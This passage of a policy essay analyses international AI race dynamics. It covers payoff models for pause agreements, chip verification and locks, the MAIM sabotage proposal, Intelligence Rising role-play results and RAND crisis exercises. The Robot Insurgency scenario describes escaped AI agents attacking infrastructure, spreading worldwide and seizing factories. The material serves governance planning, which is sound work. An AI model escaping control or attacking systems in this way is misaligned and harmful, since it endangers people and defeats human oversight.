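An agreement could also reduce the temptation to cheat by limiting how far ahead the first cheater can get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two designs on this basis. Both rely on a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip. Under a verification agreement, the processor proves to outsiders what the chip has computed, and states punish violations by other means. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most members.

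Their model gives mutual cooperation a value of 1 and winning the race a value of W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and v is the chance that the first defector would win a race that doesn't, the agreement is stable when

W × (1 − p) × v < 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, a state should keep to the agreement unless cheating first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. If p exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one third here, racing is worse than keeping to the agreement even for a state that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give this second threshold as 1/W, but that does not follow from their inequality.) A state that values winning more will cheat at lower odds. If W is 2, it will cheat for any chance above 56%, which is only slightly better than the even odds of a race that both sides start together.

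The comparison between the designs depends on v. Under a verification agreement, both sides own chips that can run anything, so a state that discovers cheating can respond at once and v stays near 50%. Under a ruleset agreement, a state that secretly finds a way round the locks has unrestricted chips while its rival's remain locked. It could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rival's chips. Locks therefore make cheating harder but more rewarding when it works, and Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be the more stable design.

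Relying on verification instead of locking chips has its own weakness: if the agreement collapses, all the unlocked chips become available for a race overnight. Aarne and Petrie also accept that locks would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, though they think this is implausible at present.

The same inequality applies to a leading state's decision to sign, so an agreement that two equal states would keep may never attract a leader. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than the agreement's value of 1, so it will refuse. It joins only if it puts the danger above about 17%, or if the weaker state offers concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.

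Aarne and Petrie recognise that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look better than it is, since most governments would rather lose to a rival state than to an uncontrolled AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%.

### The transparency-security trade-off

In the models discussed so far, more monitoring requires only money and effort. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that its main drawback is the risk to the inspected state's security. Inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. The paper uses this risk to explain why states rarely limit their arms, even though a state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by granting enough access.

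In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm, and another may monitor it and take costly action such as sanctions, counter-arming or war. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to inspection. Openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. A workable agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter the arming state from cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state is tempted to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement.

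The range of inspection levels that can sustain an agreement may be narrow. Suppose deterrence needs a 50% chance of detection, as in the opening example, and the monitoring state gets 3 from keeping the agreement. Without inspections, it could get 2 by attacking. If each ten percentage points of detection also give it information that adds 0.15 to the value of an attack, it will keep the agreement up to a detection chance of 67%, so agreement is possible between 50% and 67%. If the inspections are more revealing and every ten points add 0.25, attacking becomes the better choice above 40%. No level of inspection can then both deter cheating and keep the monitoring state from attacking, even though both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

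Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three settings. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had nothing left to hide, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. Limits on large warships were more successful because navies could count one another's ships through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers also mostly limited weapons each could monitor without the other's help.

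These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the theory applies to much of what it needs to explain. Showing that the trade-off was decisive in each case is harder. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who opposed any deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have a strong case because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to address their objections.

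AI may have an especially narrow band. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in an arms-control "dead zone", because military and civilian AI are often technically the same and checking one exposes the secrets of both. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Aarne and Petrie hope that security processors could prove that a chip obeyed a rule while revealing little else, which would lower the 0.15 in the example above. Gan's estimate of monitoring costs leaves out the exposure of secrets, so a real pause might fail sooner than his model suggests.

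Gan's model and Coe and Vaynman's model also omit false alarms, which can set off needless retaliation. Both assume that inspectors can miss a violation but never report one that did not happen. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Inspectors also learn how close the race is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that such knowledge can raise the danger. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of capability and speed wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The more the teams know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, the more risk they take. A team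 with a rival just behind it has reason to cut safety, because a small cut can decide the race.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps this trade-off but makes the outcome of the race partly random. Each of two states has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s. If it wins, its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A state with a performance lead of k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where m, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the better performer wins.

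When one of two states with equal performance cuts its safety by 0.1, it becomes ten percentage points more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5% when m = 1, but to 88% when m = 20, so states are much more tempted to cut safety when the race is more decisive (higher m).

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When private information becomes public, states that learn they are far apart compete less because the outcome is no longer in much doubt, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The reduction in competition is the larger effect except in highly decisive races. The original finding by Armstrong and colleagues thus comes from an extreme case, in which the better performer is certain to win.

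The race for the atomic bomb shows how knowing a rival's progress can calm a race. The United States hurried partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The modelled states cannot agree to stop, so the results apply only indirectly to inspection under a treaty. But inspectors checking a pause would learn much the same facts about each state's progress. If they revealed that two states were nearly level and the pause then broke down, the resulting race could be more dangerous than one between states that knew less about each other. This would matter most if a small lead in AI were decisive, which is also when states would most want a pause.

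### What a state can do about a violation

Detection deters violations only if someone is willing to punish them. In most of these models the punishment is a renewed race, which a state will start only if it prefers a mutual race to letting the violator win. In the game of chicken, a state would rather let the violator win, so its threat to race is not credible and even reliable detection does not deter violations.

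Gan shows that this could happen in practice, using technical assumptions from the AI Futures scenario. That scenario is far more dangerous than his illustrative payoffs imply, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. Such a high risk makes cooperation more valuable, but it also means the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring can sustain the agreement. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the danger of a race, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

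Sanctions could help because a state can impose them without racing. If sanctions reduced a detected cheat's payoff by a further 4 after the return to R in the opening example, it would get −3, and the required chance of detection would fall from 50% to 25%. But sanctions take time to hurt, and the cheat may complete its breakout first. They also tend to need support from other countries, which have to be shown evidence. Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which a state that reveals how it caught the cheat may lose its ability to catch the next one.

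A leading state can also offer to share other discoveries if a lagging state gives up one technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines such a pact and describes it as self-enforcing, since neither side needs an outside authority to make it comply. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

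### Threatening sabotage

A more drastic form of enforcement would not need an agreement. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Any state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

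The proposal is meant partly as a prediction. A rival's superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so a capable state would act rather than wait. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the arrangement as the likely default once governments recognise the stakes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, adds that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a system of deterrence.

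The payoff table shows why a threat of sabotage may remain credible where a threat to resume racing would not. A state that sabotages a cheat doesn't have to join a race it considers too dangerous. But the state must both detect the project and disable it. If it has a 70% chance of discovering the project in time and a 60% chance of then disabling it, the combined chance is 42%, short of the 50% that deterrence required in the opening example.

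Three RAND analysts criticised the proposal within weeks, when Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examined its likely effects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
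- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike.
- A state that expected to reach superintelligence before an attack arrived would have a reason to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, producing what the analysts called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. The Cold War balance rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, which removed the reason to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first.

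The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against covert interference with a single training run, which the proposal also includes. Karl Mueller raises a different problem with covert sabotage in the Perry World House and RAND collection. If the victim cannot tell who attacked, it has nobody in particular to punish. That may make sabotage more tempting, but it also makes it harder to deter attacks on projects that threaten nobody.

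MAIM does not need a treaty, but it still needs good monitoring. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal allows. Spotting a single finish line would not be enough either. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China cares about the gap between American capabilities and its own, and a state that always stays close behind has less reason to fear defeat. A government relying on sabotage would therefore have to keep estimating that gap, with no right to inspect.

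RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive ways to reduce the fear of falling behind. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI and make their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons over trying to win the race or slow it. If a rival's lead were less dangerous, T would fall and states would need less monitoring to sustain restraint. But Mazarr's plan also includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that no enemy could destroy it, which would also make a secret training run harder for inspectors to find.

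## Intelligence Rising: 43 role-played AI races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI. Players make decisions for states or firms, and a facilitator determines the results. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived it after taking part in a three-person role-play in 2017, which "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Colleagues at Oxford and Wichita State helped him turn the idea into a game with fixed rules.

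Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 role-played AI races in the game Intelligence Rising. How much weight those findings deserve depends on how the game works and how they studied it.

### The rules

Four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and a technology firm from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years. A typical game lasts about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years, according to CSER.

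The teams negotiate first. Each team then commits to two policy actions, described in its own words, without knowing what the others have chosen. It also assigns its AI researchers to projects. At least one action must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the designers' slides for players. The team can keep the other action and its research secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and narrates what happened.

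Every team has scores for military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power"), hacking ("cyber power") and money. The facilitator resolves actions by rolling six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. An action that gets three dice and needs one success works about 70% of the time.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries unlock which others. One branch covers language and knowledge of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The fourth and final level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or a broad collection of AI services that together could do similar work.

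New technologies also cause problems, such as unemployment or propaganda. These problems lower a shared score for global stability unless the players deal with them, and everyone loses if the score reaches zero. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. There is a US election every second turn. The result depends on a dice roll, but the facilitator also considers conditions such as the economy and foreign interference.

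A team wins if it develops transformative AI safely, or if it leads in one of the four scores by three points for a full turn. When a team deploys transformative AI, a final dice roll determines whether the system is safe. If it isn't, everyone loses. More than one team often deploys on the last turn, and each rolls separately. If two teams each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that both systems are safe is only 64%.

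### An example of a turn

In a hypothetical second turn, for example, Alphabet leads in research, China leads slightly in cyber power and global stability stands at 6. During the negotiations, the American and Chinese presidents agree to set up a joint AI safety institute, and both firms promise to support it.

Each team then writes down its moves. The United States publicly funds the institute and secretly offers Alphabet money to develop autonomous weapons. China also funds the institute, but secretly tries to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet publicly recruits scientists from abroad and secretly assigns most of its researchers to the next level of the technology tree instead of safety. Tencent does the safety research it promised.

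The facilitator rolls the dice. The institute opens. China's operation succeeds too, but the facilitator tells only the Chinese team. Alphabet makes its breakthrough, but its latest products put many people out of work, and stability falls to 5. The unemployment also hurts the American president's chances in the election, and the opposition candidate wins. On the next turn, the same players must act for a president who never agreed to the institute.

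Alphabet has already broken its promise, and China has gained from the partnership while spying on one of its members. Neither the United States nor Tencent knows about the broken promise or the spying. The turn would look like a success for cooperation to anyone who saw only the public moves.

### How the facilitators studied their own games

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. The three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, all helped design the game and co-wrote the article about it. The article notes this overlap and adds that the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent.

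After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form describing the main events and rating the prominence of eleven themes, including agreements between states or companies. Only 17 of the 43 games (40%) have a completed form. For the study, Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had facilitated none of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms that facilitator had completed. The three facilitators separately listed what they had learned, then sorted their answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard.

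The results are therefore the shared impressions of three experienced observers, not a count of what happened. The article mostly describes frequency with words such as "few", "often" and "usually". It gives no tally of agreements, although the forms could have supported one for 17 of the games. People also tend to remember dramatic events better, so the facilitators may have remembered a treaty that collapsed into war better than a quiet one that held.

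### Few agreements, and mostly late

Players agreed to slow down or share the development of transformative AI in only a few games. The article's abstract features agreements prominently, which is consistent with this result if those agreements include looser arrangements, such as joint safety research or deals that players improvise in the last minutes. But the games provide little evidence that cooperation to limit the most advanced AI arises readily.

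Much of the cooperation in the games was also between a government and its own firms. The Chinese government and the Chinese firm usually behaved as one team and often planned their moves at the same table, although nobody had told them to. The US government spent its early turns trying to win over the American firms. By mid-game, players were setting up joint organisations within each country, and towards the end governments often tried to take over their firms or form partnerships with them. These arrangements left fewer independent decision-makers, which could make a treaty easier to enforce, but they also divided the players into two opposing blocs.

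Races often led to negotiations between the two states at the end of the game, especially when players portrayed the leaders more realistically. The talks usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both sides. When players drafted a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, and the last minutes of the game brought cyberattacks or military conflict.

The pace of the game may explain part of this. A round takes about 30 minutes and represents two years, so players have minutes for talks that could occupy real officials for months. They cannot consult lawyers, test inspection equipment or send experts to visit each other's laboratories. But governments might also leave serious negotiations until a breakthrough seemed close, and would then be similarly short of time.

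### The secret defection check

When the players agree on a treaty, an optional rule lets the facilitator test it. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and tells it how easy defection would be. Defection is harder the more effort the parties have put into verification. There is usually at least one defector, a team with significant AI research capacity.

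This is the study's most direct evidence that agreements break, but it is weaker than it sounds, because agreements can break often even when most players usually keep their word. If four parties sign a treaty and each independently has a 16% chance of defecting, there is about an even chance that at least one will defect. If only two sign, the chance is 29%.

The number of treaties is also very small. If "few" means four, and three of them had a defector, the true defection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, even if those four games were a random sample.

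Firms can also break agreements. They hold much of the research capacity in the game, and American firms acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese firms did. In one of the article's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing them. The US government would have failed to control the company, but China could not easily distinguish that from deliberate cheating by the US government.

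The check may encourage defection, because the facilitator privately offers cheating as an option to players who had not considered it. Real governments would presumably think of cheating without prompting. But they would have to hide the project from their own officials and from foreign intelligence for years, while a player can cheat with a one-word answer.

### Elections and broken promises

US elections disrupted long-term plans. In the turn before an election, the American team sometimes used both its policy actions to help the president or his party win. If power then passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president often abandoned the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American commitments. The facilitators found that these transitions tended to lead to bad outcomes for the world.

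The effect varied with how the players portrayed the new president, and even US citizens had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The result therefore partly reflects what the players, many of them European, expected of a Republican administration. Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the conditions of the race were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening outside the game at the time.

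The facilitators also found China more consistent and predictable than the United States, partly because the rules impose regular elections on the American team and no comparable event on the Chinese one. Adding leadership struggles or an economic crisis in Beijing might have made China less steady. The games still illustrate that a promise can fail without any cheating when the leader who made it is replaced.

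### Attacks by the side that is behind

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI. In a typical case, China and Tencent launched a joint cyber operation against Alphabet to halt its research or steal the results. Some conflicts involved troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games a player used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It killed people, destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the remaining players a reason to rush deployment.

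Theft was more common than open attack and among the most frequent events in all the games. Often one bloc led in research while the other led in hacking, so a single successful operation could erase years of advantage. The facilitators thought building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up armies, possibly because players could do it in secret. Players also seemed to feel a cyberattack broke fewer norms.

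These games are relevant to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal that relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking AI dominance. In the games that ended in an attack, the risk of attack had not deterred the leader. Threats may have worked in other games, but those games would have left the facilitators no attack to remember. It may also matter that players had not announced in advance what would provoke them.

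The rules probably made attacks more frequent. Cyber power and hard power are among the few tools a lagging team has, and a big enough lead in either wins the game. If a rival is about to deploy, a team that does nothing will lose whether or not the rival's system is safe, so it risks little by attacking, whereas a real government might lose a great deal, including its cities.

The facilitators nevertheless became more worried about war. In their view, the side that is behind in the race attacks because it fears for its survival as an independent state, and even excellent safety work by the leading side does not remove that fear. Over several years of games, they often saw strong safety efforts fail for this reason. They concluded that the best outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy and values, whoever develops transformative AI first.

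Such a guarantee would make winning less valuable and losing less harmful, which makes restraint easier in the earlier payoff models. But it is hard to make credible. China could promise to let Western states build their own systems later, then break the promise once it had a decisive advantage. The article suggests that both sides would need to build technical safeguards into the AI and watch each other do so, which would mean giving each other access to their most sensitive projects.

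The two sides would also have to agree on what autonomy includes. A state might keep its borders and constitution but depend on its rival's AI, with the rival's censorship or surveillance rules built in. The article adds that existing territorial disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, may be just as hard to settle. It does not report how many games had an autonomy guarantee or how those games ended, so the recommendation rests mainly on the facilitators' understanding of why the attacks happened.

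### No team waited

No team in any of the games delayed deploying transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about AI risk before they arrived, and those playing firms had often spent the game telling others how important safety was.

This finding doesn't depend on how anyone interprets "often", and it contradicts what many of the players believed. Journalists have seen the same thing happen. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After a turn in which no team put any resources into safety, Gruetzemacher, the moderator, warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, but they kept racing. One team later deployed a model that it was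 not sure was safe, and in the game's story the model wiped out humanity.

The victory conditions could explain much of this behaviour. Suppose a team could deploy now with a 70% chance of safety, or wait one turn and raise that chance to 90%. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that a rival deploys first, with a 70% chance of safety, and ends the game.

| The team's aim | Deploy now | Wait one turn |
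|---|---|---|
| To win the game itself | 70% | 54% |
| To see transformative AI arrive safely, whoever builds it | 70% | 82% |

A team that wants to win should deploy, even though waiting would be better for the world. The slides list ways for a player's own team to win and for everyone to lose, but none for rivals to win together. The article acknowledges that the game is implicitly zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

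The slides also announce four to six rounds, so players can tell roughly when the last one is coming, and knowing that undermines restraint. By the last round, they have been playing for hours. Real governments would not know which round was the last, and they would have to live with the results of their decision.

Still, a real firm or government may face similar incentives. Shareholders or voters might reward it for building advanced AI first and give it no credit for a rival's safe system. To the extent that they do, the game's victory conditions describe the problem reasonably well.

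### What went with good outcomes

Games tended to end better when the two states coordinated, for example by sharing research, working together on AI safety or setting common rules. Pausing development before anyone reached transformative AI also often helped, because it left time to check that the technology was safe. The facilitators call this cautious approach "perhaps less realistic". These players stopped before anyone had a finished system to deploy, so their pauses are consistent with the finding that no team delayed deployment.

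In the facilitators' judgement, the best chance of success came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and eventually signing a treaty with rigorous verification. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, but that alone did not guarantee a good outcome. Even when a treaty held and nobody tried to cheat, the game typically still ended with a roll of the dice, because the technical safety problem might remain unsolved.

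*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), an earlier article by the same three designers, provides some support. It describes first impressions from more than 30 events with older versions of the game. Agreements were easier to reach when players leaned towards cooperation, when they started early and then expanded their agreements, or when they recognised a common threat, such as a major accident. Players facing such a threat could even overlook earlier spying and sabotage.

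It is hard to tell from this what caused the good outcomes. Players who trusted each other from the start may have been more likely to sign a treaty and to keep it, whatever its terms. The benefit of verification is also partly assumed, because the facilitator makes defection harder when the parties have invested in verification. The games show that players sometimes make that investment, but they can't show that inspectors would catch a hidden AI project.

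### The players, the facilitators and the rules

Role-play is worth taking seriously as a way to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions. It is unknown whether role-play keeps this advantage when the decisions involve a technology that does not exist yet and span ten or more years.

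The players of Intelligence Rising were well informed about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. But groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth, often through circles already interested in AI risk. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk very seriously. Such players probably try harder to cooperate than governments would. If so, the scarcity of treaties is more discouraging than it looks, because the rules pushed players towards racing, often against their convictions.

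Few players could speak for Chinese leaders. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 elsewhere in Europe, 1 in Singapore and 8 online. Most players were American or European and felt much more comfortable in Western roles, though the article notes that confidence need not mean accuracy. Its finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States therefore reflects how mostly Western players imagined China would act. Chinese officials might have been either more willing or less willing than these players to accept inspections and agreements.

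The facilitators also had wide discretion to judge whether an unusual action could work and how safe a new AI system was. Their judgments sometimes differed, but they shared a general outlook. According to TIME, the rules are based on the view that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous. CSER says one purpose of the game is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". A game that reliably ended in a well-managed treaty would be less useful for that.

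Other rules lead fairly directly to the results. The designers made technology advance faster than they expected at the time, although they later found that real progress had been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. They also set up the game so that firms would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted first. A government had only two actions every two years and could hardly keep up, so the finding that governments are slow and reactive is largely a consequence of the design. Teams must also assign all their researchers every turn, so they continue racing by default and can pause only by deliberately moving researchers to safety work or products.

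The designers formalised the victory conditions only after the 2019 article, so comparing the earlier and later versions helps to isolate their effect. In almost all the earlier games, players put as many resources as they could into ever more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and previous advances had proved dangerous. The promise of winning is therefore not the only reason players race. But Avin and colleagues also reported that alliances could prove stable, including those between governments, which is more hopeful than the results of the later games. The formal victory conditions may have made agreements more fragile, but much else changed between the versions, including the technology tree and the move online. Only games with and without a shared victory, played by similar groups, could settle the question.

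## RAND's crisis exercises with policy experts

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior US officials who must advise the president during a sudden AI crisis. Intelligence Rising rewards players for winning a race, which may explain much of their reluctance to stop. RAND's exercises don't, so they give some idea of what informed people recommend without that incentive.

### How a session works

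*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Participants speak for the interests of their assigned departments but don't have to imitate the people who currently run them.

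A session lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the committee on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The participants ask questions, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared and advise the president on a response. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The participants advise the president again and review their first decision.

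Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare notes from different runs of the same scenario to identify the judgments the advice depended on and the tools and plans participants wanted. They include tools and plans that participants only implied they wanted, so some findings are the analysts' interpretation.

By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to team member Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. The three reports compared below cover 20 sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a Chinese bid for AGI. Smith and colleagues describe an attack by AI agents that have escaped human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the accidental release of an AI-generated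 virus.

| Scenario | Runs and participants | Crisis | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs, designed for 10 to 16 people each | China plans to reach AGI within a year, then a US firm claims to have reached it | Better knowledge of AI progress at home and abroad, and a framework for working with AI firms; they split over whether to race or seek an understanding with China |
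| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 people | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Fast attribution, backup systems, shutdown plans and a back channel to China |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 people | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and others seek similar weapons | Biological surveillance, early warning and better intelligence |

In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, the United States faces a Chinese advantage in AI-enabled cyber operations. Like Two Moonshots, it is about a rival's strength rather than a shared accident.

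### A rival's bid for AGI

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies move faster. They also saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how far to go, which Predd and colleagues connect to two judgments.

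In RAND's exercises, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants' views on this question also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

Participants also disagreed about whether AI itself was a greater danger than falling behind China. Those who worried more about China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an "entente", or understanding, with Beijing.

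The two judgments correspond closely to the expected gain from getting ahead and the danger of rushing in Abraham and colleagues' payoff model. Suppose two committee members both put the danger at 10 and agree that accelerating alone would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The first thinks winning is worth 80 more than coming second, so she expects to gain 24 and sees a prisoner's dilemma. The second thinks winning is worth only 20 more, so he expects to gain 6 and sees a stag hunt, in which restraint makes sense if China is at least 60% likely to hold back too.

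Two advisers who have heard the same briefing could give a president opposite advice, so a change of advisers could end a policy of restraint even if China had done nothing new.

The beliefs may not have caused the recommendations, though, because people who already favour a hard line on China may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The second turn also complicates the result. The company claiming to have AGI in that turn is American, so participants were responding to a possible American lead as well as a Chinese threat.

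The committee had to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really achieved what it claimed, and it couldn't easily check either. Participants' estimates of how long they had to respond depended partly on how they defined AGI. A government that cannot assess a company in its own country would presumably find it even harder to tell whether a rival was keeping to an agreement.

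### An attack with no known author

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The US government does not know who is responsible. A week later in the game, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

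In the first turn, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

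Participants saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

After the second briefing, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a discreet back channel to Beijing that both governments would set up before a crisis and use to coordinate their response. Such contacts would be hard to establish in the time the scenario allowed. One group added that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to communicate.

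The participants still distrusted China and wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the United States while it responded to the attack. They also discussed counterattacks on the AI, ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Chinese officials could mistake the use of such a weapon for an attack on their own forces, which is another reason to have a channel ready.

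In the exercise, the second briefing settles who was responsible, but in a real crisis intelligence agencies might be only 70% sure that no state was involved. Some officials would then prepare to cooperate with China while others prepared to fight it. The possible explanations also overlap. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the attack would be an accident, but many Americans would still hold China responsible. Participants wanted to be able to trace an agent's origin or owner and to distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. Without that ability, a single new intelligence report could reverse their willingness to cooperate.

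### Whether a shared accident made contact with Beijing easier

In the published results, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible for the crisis. In Two Moonshots, the participants who supported an understanding with China emphasised safety risks, while others wanted to get or stay ahead.

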